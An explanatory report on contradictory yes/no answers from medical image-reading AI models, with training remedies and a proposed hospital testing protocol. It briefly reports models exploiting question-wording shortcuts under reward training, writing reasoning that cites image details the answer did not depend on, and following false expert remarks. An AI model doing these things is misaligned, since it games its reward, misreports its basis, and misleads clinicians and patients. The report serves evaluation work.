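Training on contradictory pairs would stop a model from meeting the objective by always answering yes, but it wouldn't force the model to use the image. Let *a* be the probability that the model answers yes to "Is this image abnormal?" and *b* the probability that it answers yes to "Is this image normal?" A simple penalty for incoherence is (*a* + *b* − 1)², which is zero whenever the two probabilities add up to 1, whatever the image shows.

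The table shows the average penalty for three invented models, tested on equal numbers of normal and abnormal images.

| Model | Average penalty | Questions right |
|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 1 | 50% |
| Always answers as if the image were abnormal | 0 | 50% |
| Reads the image, with independent errors on 20% of questions | 0.32 | 80% |

Changing the first model's answer to just one question would remove its penalty and turn it into the second model. The third model is the only useful one, yet it has a higher penalty than the second.

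Training on the correct answers as well would help, but only if the wording of the question doesn't predict them. Suppose 90% of the X-rays shown with "Is cardiomegaly present?" do show it. A model can learn to always answer yes to this question and no to "Is cardiomegaly absent?" Its answers would be coherent and 90% correct without using the image.

The crossed test suggests a better design for training data. Each question would appear equally often with images where the answer is yes and images where it is no. A model that ignored either the image or the question's polarity would then get only 50% right. A model could still learn visual shortcuts or memorize the training images, so researchers would need to test it on new images, preferably from other hospitals.

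### Rewarding correct answers can also reduce image use

*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) studied training that rewards correct answers instead of consistency. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and receives a reward if the answer matches the recorded one, regardless of how the model reached it.

They compared three versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on 400 questions, 100 each from VQA-RAD, SLAKE, PathVQA and PMC-VQA. One version had no medical fine-tuning, one was trained on medical text alone, and one was trained on medical images with questions.

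| Version | Accuracy | Accuracy with another image | Answers changed by another image |
|---|---|---|---|
| No medical fine-tuning | 56.5% | 43.8% | 48.2% |
| Trained on text | 56.2% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Trained on images and text | 58.8% | 48.8% | 39.8% |

Training on images and text raised accuracy by only about nine questions out of 400, which could be chance. The number of answers that changed with the image fell by about 34, which is less likely to be chance. But the same answer may be right for both images, so Zafar and colleagues can't conclude that the 60.2% of answers that stayed the same "ignore image content entirely".

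The clearest evidence comes from PMC-VQA, whose training questions the medically fine-tuned version had learned from. Fine-tuning raised accuracy there from 50% to 57% with the right images and from 25% to 44% with the wrong ones. Because the gain was larger with the wrong images, the model had probably learned to predict answers from the questions.

On VQA-RAD, the two measures of image use conflict. After training on images and text, swapping the image changed fewer answers (29%, down from 43%) but reduced accuracy more (by 17 points, up from 9). Zafar and colleagues attribute the larger loss to better use of text patterns. This seems unlikely, since a pattern in the question alone would help equally with either image.

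A simpler explanation is that the trained model made fewer arbitrary changes. If every question had two possible answers, we can calculate that cases where the model was right only with the real image fell slightly, from 26 to 23, while cases where it was right only with the wrong image fell from 17 to 6. A lower rate of changed answers can therefore be an improvement.

The text-trained version scored 56% on PathVQA with the right images and 65% with the wrong ones. The margin of error for the difference runs from 21 points worse with the right images to 5 points better, so the difference may be due to chance. Cohere Labs' *When AI Doctors "See" What Isn't There*, an article about the study, nevertheless explains it by saying that the actual image had become a distraction.

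The models' written reasoning didn't show whether they had used the image. The model trained on images and text described visual details in 70% of its replies. In 61% of those cases, it gave the same answer when shown a different image.

### Teaching a model to notice "no"

A narrower approach is to correct how a model processes negation. Negation-Aware Selective Training (NAST), which Abbasi and colleagues developed for CLIP-type models, first finds which layers of the text network respond to negation.

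The researchers use the model to score how well an X-ray matches a true sentence, such as "severe edema", and its opposite, "no edema". They then run the model on the true sentence again, but replace its internal state at one layer with the state from the opposite sentence. If the original scores are 0.30 and 0.26, and the replacement lowers the first to 0.27, that layer accounts for 0.03 of the 0.04 difference, or 75%. The effect was strongest in the first four layers.

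During training, layers with a larger effect receive larger updates. The researchers rescale the effects to between 0 and 1 and multiply each layer's update by the square root of its rescaled effect, so a layer with a value of 0.25 gets half its normal update. The training data contain about a million image-text pairs, including false descriptions that change only one detail, such as whether a finding is present, where it is or how severe it is.

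On MedNeg-Bench, NAST reduced the accuracy gap between affirmative and negated wordings from 15.4 to 2.8 points, while ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 9.8. The layer weights may not explain the whole difference between the two methods, because ordinary fine-tuning also left out the training examples with several competing descriptions. Accuracy at choosing the right description rose from 24.6% to 55.6% with negation and from 46.2% to 59.8% without it, so handling of negation improved without making accuracy on affirmative descriptions worse.

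NAST leaves the image network unchanged, so it can't damage that part of the model. The model could still favor sentences that are typical of chest X-rays in general, and an image-swap control would show how much of the gain depends on the right X-ray. Abbasi and colleagues tested only CLIP-type models, so the method may not work on models that write answers.

### Suppressing one internal feature

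*PSF-Med* traces some of MedGemma-4B's changed answers to a single internal feature. The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into thousands of features, only a few of which are active at once. Feature 3818 was strongly active for formal questions such as "Is cardiomegaly present?" and nearly inactive for casual ones such as "Big heart?" When it was active, the model was more likely to answer no.

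In 158 cases where a rewording had changed the answer, the researchers removed the change in this feature. On average, this reversed 45% of the shift in the margin between yes and no, and restored the original answer in 23 cases. They then set the feature to zero for all 4,407 questions in a MIMIC-CXR test.

| Method | Paraphrase flip rate | Accuracy | Same answer with a blank image | Different answer after a swap |
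|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 15.6% | 78.2% | 66.4% | 30.8% |
| Feature suppressed | 10.8% | 76.9% | 63.1% | 32.4% |
| Standard question wording | 12.4% | 77.6% | 65.9% | 30.2% |
| Both | 9.2% | 76.1% | 62.4% | 33.1% |

Suppressing the feature lowered the flip rate by a relative 31% and accuracy by 1.3 points. Unlike the fine-tuned MedGemma in *Consistent but Dangerous*, the model kept fewer of its answers when the image was removed. The changes in the last two columns are small, but they don't suggest that the model became more consistent by using the image less.

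The third row comes from rewriting every question as "Is [finding] present in this chest radiograph?" This would be risky for contradictory pairs, because software that rewrote "Is pneumonia absent?" in this form would also have to reverse the model's answer. The two answers would then always be opposite, whether or not the model had used the image.

### Replacing "No X" with "X"

The largest improvement comes from a rule that doesn't change the model at all. *CXR-ContraBench* applies it to a model's choice when four conditions hold:

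1. Exactly one option is negated, such as "No consolidation".
2. The model picked that option.
3. The question clearly asks which finding is present or which is absent.
4. Exactly one other option names the same finding without "No".

The rule then replaces "No consolidation" with "Consolidation". On the 235 questions about findings that were present, it changed 153 of MedGemma-4B's answers, all from wrong to right. This raised the model's correct answers from 74 to 227 and its accuracy from 31.49% to 96.60%.

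The rule does not use the image. In each of these questions, the correct answer also appears with "No" in front, so a program could score 100% without a model or an X-ray by finding the negated option and choosing the option it negates.

The table adds an invented model that always picks the negated option.

| Model | Accuracy before the rule | Accuracy after the rule |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 31.49% | 96.60% |
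| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30.21% | 95.32% |
| GPT-4o | 62.55% | 73.19% |
| LLaVA-Med | 74.04% | 74.04% |
| Always picks "No X" (invented) | 0% | 100% |

Models get higher corrected scores when their errors are the kind that the rule can repair. GPT-4o and LLaVA-Med gave about twice as many right answers as MedGemma-4B before the correction, but MedGemma-4B scored much higher than both after it. Its 56.67% in the control without negated options better reflects how well it recognized the findings.

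*CXR-ContraBench* presents the rule as a way to analyze one type of error, not as a general improvement in reading X-rays. On 1,000 ordinary questions from ReXVQA, the rule changed fewer than 1% of each model's answers. In larger ReXVQA tests of MedGemma, the accuracy gains were too small to distinguish from chance.

The 235 questions don't include a case where the same question and options are used for a patient with clear lungs. If a clinic had such a case, the rule would change "No consolidation" to "Consolidation".

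## How could the test be built into clinical AI evaluation?

A hospital could ask a system contradictory questions before buying it, to measure how often it contradicts itself. It could also ask them during daily use and withhold answers that conflict. Neither use has an established protocol, so the steps below are a proposal. They draw on existing guidelines for medical AI studies and on the weaknesses of the published tests.

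### Define the use and the harm

A wrong answer can cause different kinds of harm, depending on the patient:

| Image | Wrong answer | Likely harm |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | No to "Is this image abnormal?" or yes to "Is this image normal?" | A missed or delayed diagnosis |
| Normal | Yes to "Is this image abnormal?" or no to "Is this image normal?" | Needless scans, biopsies and worry |

A system might answer yes to both "Is this image abnormal?" and "Is this image normal?" for every X-ray. In a clinic that asks only the first question, it would miss no disease but raise a false alarm for every healthy patient. In a clinic that asks only the second, it would clear everyone, including patients with cancer. The system's identical-answer rate is 100% in both clinics, so a tester can't judge the danger without knowing which question the staff will ask.

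Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues (2025), in *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*, ask researchers to state the intended input, the user and the level of human oversight. For this test, the statement should also give the exact question and what happens after each answer. A tool that moves suspicious X-rays to the top of a radiologist's list can acceptably raise more false alarms than one that orders biopsies. A tool that lets a patient go home before a radiologist has seen the X-ray must miss very little.

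The test puts each question in its own conversation, but a doctor using a chat tool will ask follow-up questions in the same one. When Mishra and colleagues surveyed 50 clinicians in India and Thailand, 89.4% preferred systems that hold a dialogue. It makes sense to base the main result on separate conversations, then repeat some pairs within one conversation to find out what users would see.

In the same survey, 78.7% of respondents wanted support for several views of a patient. If a tool receives both a frontal and a side view, the questions should be about the whole examination, because a finding may show on only one view.

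The tester should also choose the pass mark before seeing the results. There is no accepted limit for the identical-answer rate. A limit on that rate alone would pass a system that calls every image abnormal, so the pass mark needs a minimum pair accuracy (both answers right) for abnormal images and another for normal ones.

### Choose the images

The labels need as much care as the questions. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask researchers to report who labelled the images, their qualifications and the instructions they followed. They also ask how much the labels vary between readers and for the same reader over time.

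A reasonable minimum for a contradictory-question test would be two radiologists who label each examination independently and a third who reviews disagreements. Examinations that remain in dispute belong in a separate group. The same radiologists could answer both questions about a sample of the images, with several weeks between the two questions. Their answers would supply the human comparison missing from published work, with little extra effort if they are already labelling some images twice.

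The images should also be new to the model. Park, Suh and colleagues (2025) warn in *Minimum Reporting Items for Clear Evaluation of Accuracy Reports* that a model's training data may include test material from the internet. The VQA-RAD images came from MedPix, an online database, so they are a poor basis for a purchasing decision. A hospital's own recent examinations are safer, and they also show how the system handles local scanners and patients.

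### Check every pair, then look for shortcuts

Checking a sample of the questions isn't enough. The two reviewers of ProbMed, the set of paired questions by Yan and colleagues, accepted 97.79% of the questions they sampled. If the whole dataset has the same error rate, about 1,260 of its 57,132 questions are wrong. A pair is flawed if either question is wrong, so up to 4.4% of pairs could be flawed. That would be a serious problem when testing a good system, which might truly give identical answers to only 3% of pairs.

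If a test uses the same two questions for every image, clinicians can check the wording once and then confirm that it suits each image. If the questions are about particular findings, clinicians need to check each pair separately.

A medically correct item can still give away its answer. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MedQA-MM*, examined 7,706 multiple-choice questions from six medical datasets to find out how often this happens. They first flagged suspicious features, such as a correct option that was longer than the others. They then tested models with parts of the question missing. Averaged over 13 model configurations, the scores were:

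| What the model received | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Image, question and options | 62.63% |
| Question and options | 53.96% |
| Image and options | 43.84% |
| Options only | 29.71% |

Removing the image cost less than nine points, so a high score on these questions is weak evidence of skill at reading images.

The next step was to remove a suspected cue and see whether accuracy changed. In 306 questions where the correct option was longer or more specific than the others, GPT-5.4 reworded the options to narrow the gap without changing the correct answer. Accuracy fell by 6.58 points, and models chose the edited wrong options more often. Experts reviewed 150 of these and similar edits and judged 142 medically valid.

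Yes/no questions have no long options to give the answer away. If each question appears equally often with normal and abnormal images, its wording can't predict the answer either. But marks on the images still can. If a radiologist has drawn an arrow on every abnormal X-ray, a model that looks only for arrows can answer both contradictory questions correctly about every image. It will also pass the crossed test, which asks both questions about a normal and an abnormal image.

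Such marks are common. Among 13,940 images, Wang and colleagues counted 4,970 visible marks or overlays and 955 cues from devices or other treatment material. Many are harmless, and only some models depended on them. When the researchers erased arrows, circles and similar hints from 200 cases, GPT-5.4-mini's accuracy fell by 3.55 points, while some other models lost little accuracy.

Devices are harder to deal with because erasing a chest tube could damage the image. Wang and colleagues prefer to exclude a case if the device reveals the answer and isn't part of what the question is meant to test. For contradictory pairs, it would be better to include some normal X-rays with devices too, if the definition of "normal" allows them, so that the presence of a device no longer indicates an abnormal image.

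Wang and colleagues used their audit to build a harder set of 1,000 questions, also called MedQA-MM, from 4,432 candidates. Models scored 5.21% on it without images and 26.59% with everything provided. The score without images is far below the 20% expected from guessing on a five-option question, probably because the selection favored questions that models had failed without the image. In a separate analysis, 29 of 70 errors involved problems with the question or data, the largest category.

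A hospital should choose its images and questions before running the system. If it keeps only the question pairs that models fail, it will collect badly written pairs along with difficult ones, and it will learn little about how the system performs on ordinary patients.

### Run the test

With the items fixed, the test can run in this order:

1. Record the model's exact version, the date, the instructions and the settings.
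2. Ask both questions about every image in separate conversations.
3. Repeat both questions with the same image, to measure random variation.
4. Repeat them with other images and without an image, to see what the answers depend on.
5. Count unusable replies separately from wrong ones.
6. Have a person read a sample of replies to check the scoring.

The exact model version matters because companies update their models. Park and colleagues note that a chat service labelled "gpt-4o" could have been running any of several versions. A hospital should therefore repeat the test after every update and compare the results pair by pair. If an update fixes 12 contradictions and creates 10 new ones, the overall contradiction rate will barely change, but the system will behave differently for 22 patients.

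Evaluators could also repeat some pairs with a misleading remark added. *Cognitive Biases Can Mislead Radiology LLMs*, an August 2026 article from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a University of Toronto study of ten models. On 200 questions with images, average accuracy fell from 59.5% with neutral wording to 14.6% when the prompt included a confident, expert-sounding statement that was wrong. Guessing among the four options would have scored 25%, so the models must often have followed the false suggestion.

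### How many pairs are enough?

For independent pairs, the usual approximation for the number needed is:

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

Here *p* is the expected identical-answer rate, *d* is the margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. If the expected rate is 10% and the tester wants a margin of 5 percentage points, the required sample is 3.84 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 0.05², or about 138 pairs.

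| Expected identical-answer rate | Pairs for a margin of 5 points | Pairs for a margin of 3 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 138 | 384 |
| 20% | 246 | 683 |
| 30% | 323 | 896 |

These numbers apply to each group for which the tester wants a separate result. Normal and abnormal images would need 138 pairs each, or 276 in total. Five findings at three hospitals would make 15 groups, or 2,070 pairs. Few hospitals could collect that many, so they should choose the most important groups in advance and report the wider margins of error for the rest. With 30 pairs, a rate of 10% has a margin of about 11 points.

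The formula doesn't work when a system makes no errors, because it would give a margin of zero. Suppose a system never contradicts itself in 300 pairs. If its true rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no contradictions would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The test therefore can't rule out a rate of about 1%, which would mean 100 contradictions in every 10,000 patients.

All of this assumes that the pairs are independent, but four images of the same patient are likely to cause similar errors. The usual correction multiplies the required number of pairs by:

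1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ

Here *m* is the number of pairs per patient and ρ measures how similar the results are within one patient, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). With four pairs per patient and ρ = 0.5, the factor is 2.5, so the tester would need 345 pairs instead of 138, from about 87 patients. If 300 pairs produced no contradictions, they would count as only 120, and the contradiction rate that the test can't rule out would rise from about 1% to about 2.5%. The simplest solution is to use one examination per patient.

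Repeated runs don't increase the sample size either. Wang and colleagues ran each edited question 20 times per model, but averaged the runs before calculating the margin of error. Similarly, asking the same two questions about 1,000 patients gives a precise result for those questions, but a different pair of opposites could produce a different rate.

### Report where the failures occur

An overall rate can hide a failure at one hospital. Here are invented results for 250 abnormal X-rays:

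| | Pairs | Yes to both | No to both | Both wrong | Identical-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 200 | 5 | 3 | 6 | 4% |
| Hospital B | 50 | 2 | 15 | 1 | 34% |
| Total | 250 | 7 | 18 | 7 | 10% |

The overall rate of 10% does not match the rate at either hospital. The separate columns also show how many patients could be harmed. If both hospitals ask only "Is this image abnormal?", the system will miss the patients for whom it answered no to both questions and those for whom it answered both incorrectly. That is 9 of 200 patients at Hospital A (4.5%) and 16 of 50 at Hospital B (32%).

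The same breakdown is useful for each finding and patient group, such as children or patients X-rayed in bed. Tejani and colleagues already ask for patient characteristics, tests on data from outside the developer's institution, and an analysis of failed cases. The report should also give the results of the image controls.

### Withholding contradictory answers

A hospital could also run the test on every patient's image. The software would ask the model both questions in the background and show the answer only if the two replies are consistent. This doesn't require labeled correct answers.

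Yan and colleagues' VQA-RAD results, for models released before 2025, give an idea of the effect. The figures below again come from the published accuracies.

| Model | Pairs withheld | Remaining pairs with both answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30% | 78% (65 of 83) |
| Gemini Pro | 36% | 71% (53 of 75) |
| GPT-4V | 49% | 67% (40 of 60) |
| RadFM | 58% | 92% (46 of 50) |
| LLaVA-v1 | 74% | 97% (30 of 31) |

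Without the check, GPT-4o answered about 70% of the individual questions correctly. The check would withhold its answers to the 30% of pairs where it contradicted itself, raising accuracy on the remaining questions to 78%. In 18 of the remaining pairs, GPT-4o answered both questions wrong without contradicting itself, so the check would miss these errors.

LLaVA-v1 seems to do best, but its 97% score would probably be lower in a clinic, because a model could get many of these question pairs right just by reacting to words such as "not".

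The benefit depends on whether a model's errors on the two questions coincide. For example, two models might each answer 90% of questions correctly in a clinic where 100 of 1,000 patients have an abnormal X-ray. The first model's errors on the two questions are independent. The second model misjudges 10% of the X-rays and answers both questions about each of them according to its wrong judgment.

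| | Diseases missed | False alarms | Answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either model, asked only "Is this image abnormal?" | 10 | 90 | 0 |
| First model, with the check | 1 | 9 | 180 |
| Second model, with the check | 10 | 90 | 0 |

The check prevents nine out of ten of the first model's errors, provided that a radiologist reads the 180 withheld cases correctly. It prevents none of the second model's errors. A hospital therefore has to use labelled images to measure what share of a model's errors are coherent before relying on the check.

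A doctor's mistaken remark, such as "I think this is normal", could also lead to coherent errors, so the software should leave such remarks out of the background questions. In the Toronto study, warning models about misleading prompts restored only part of the lost accuracy.

Staff also need to see that the system has withheld an answer. If the screen stays blank, a busy doctor might assume the system found nothing wrong.

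### Cost and workload

Computing is probably the smaller expense. Asking two questions about each of 276 images under six image conditions would take 3,312 conversations, and running each three times would take nearly 10,000. Park and colleagues note that paying a company per use can become expensive at scale. Running a model locally costs little per question and keeps patients' images inside the hospital, but it requires suitable hardware and technical skill.

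The radiologists' time is harder to reduce. If three radiologists each spend two minutes on every image, labelling 276 images takes almost 28 hours of their combined time, not counting time spent discussing difficult cases. A hospital can reuse the labels when it tests an updated version of the model, as long as the developer hasn't seen them.

In daily use, the check doubles the number of questions to the model. If radiologists read every X-ray anyway, they lose only the model's help when an answer is withheld. But if the tool is meant to spare them from reading some X-rays, withholding 30% of its answers removes much of the benefit.

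### Preventing developers from training to the test

If hospitals published their question pairs and set a pass mark, developers would have a reason to train on those pairs. Developers could also add a rule that reverses one answer whenever a model gives the same answer to both questions in a pair.

A hospital can make training on the published test less rewarding by keeping some images and wordings secret. If a system contradicts itself in 2% of published pairs but 20% of comparable secret ones, its developer has probably trained it on the published wording. The hospital has to keep the secret material from the developer's staff too, because, as Park and colleagues point out, people who know the test can write prompts that favor it even if they never put the test data into the model.

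Hospitals should also ask whether any software changes the answers before users see them. The TRIPOD-LLM guideline already recommends that researchers specify both a model's initial output and its processed output. A tester who has both can tell whether the model answered coherently or a rule corrected its answers afterward.

### What do guidelines and regulations require?

None of the three reporting guidelines used above requires contradictory questions. Each has an item under which researchers could report such a test:

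| Guideline | Published | Closest item |
|---|---|---|
| CLAIM, 2024 update | July 2024 | Robustness or sensitivity analysis |
| TRIPOD-LLM | January 2025 | Consistency of outputs |
| MI-CLEAR-LLM, 2025 update | December 2025 | Reliability over repeated attempts |

A study can easily satisfy these items without asking opposite questions. For example, a model that always answers yes is perfectly reliable over repeated attempts. In TRIPOD-LLM, the item on measures of consistency applies to long answers, summaries and several other tasks, but not to classification. Multiple-choice questions count as classification under the guideline, so yes/no questions probably fall outside this item. However, a more general item covers the consistency of outputs in studies that evaluate a model.

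Reporting guidelines also only tell researchers what to disclose, so a study could report that its model contradicts itself in 80% of pairs and still comply fully. Many studies don't disclose enough. *Insufficient reporting quality in large language model studies* (Suh, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared 246 radiology studies from late 2022 to the end of 2024 with items from MI-CLEAR-LLM.

Newer guidelines cover models that read images in more detail. *Reporting checklist for foundation and large language models in medical research (REFINE)* (2026) includes items such as the type of image encoder and how the model combines images with text. In *Position*, Tariq, Lahiri and colleagues (2025) argue for clear, standardized reporting on medical VLMs in particular. As a further proposal, any of these guidelines could add a line on reporting the identical-answer rate and pair accuracy whenever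 a study relies on yes/no questions.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance on AI-enabled medical devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers report performance for different groups of patients, but it doesn't recommend testing with contradictory questions. FDA guidance isn't legally binding.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closer. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, and their instructions must state how accurate they are. Answering yes to both "Is this image normal?" and "Is this image abnormal?" is an inconsistency in the ordinary sense, so a manufacturer could reasonably include the test in its evidence. But the article doesn't prescribe any particular test, and its requirements don't yet apply to AI in medical devices.
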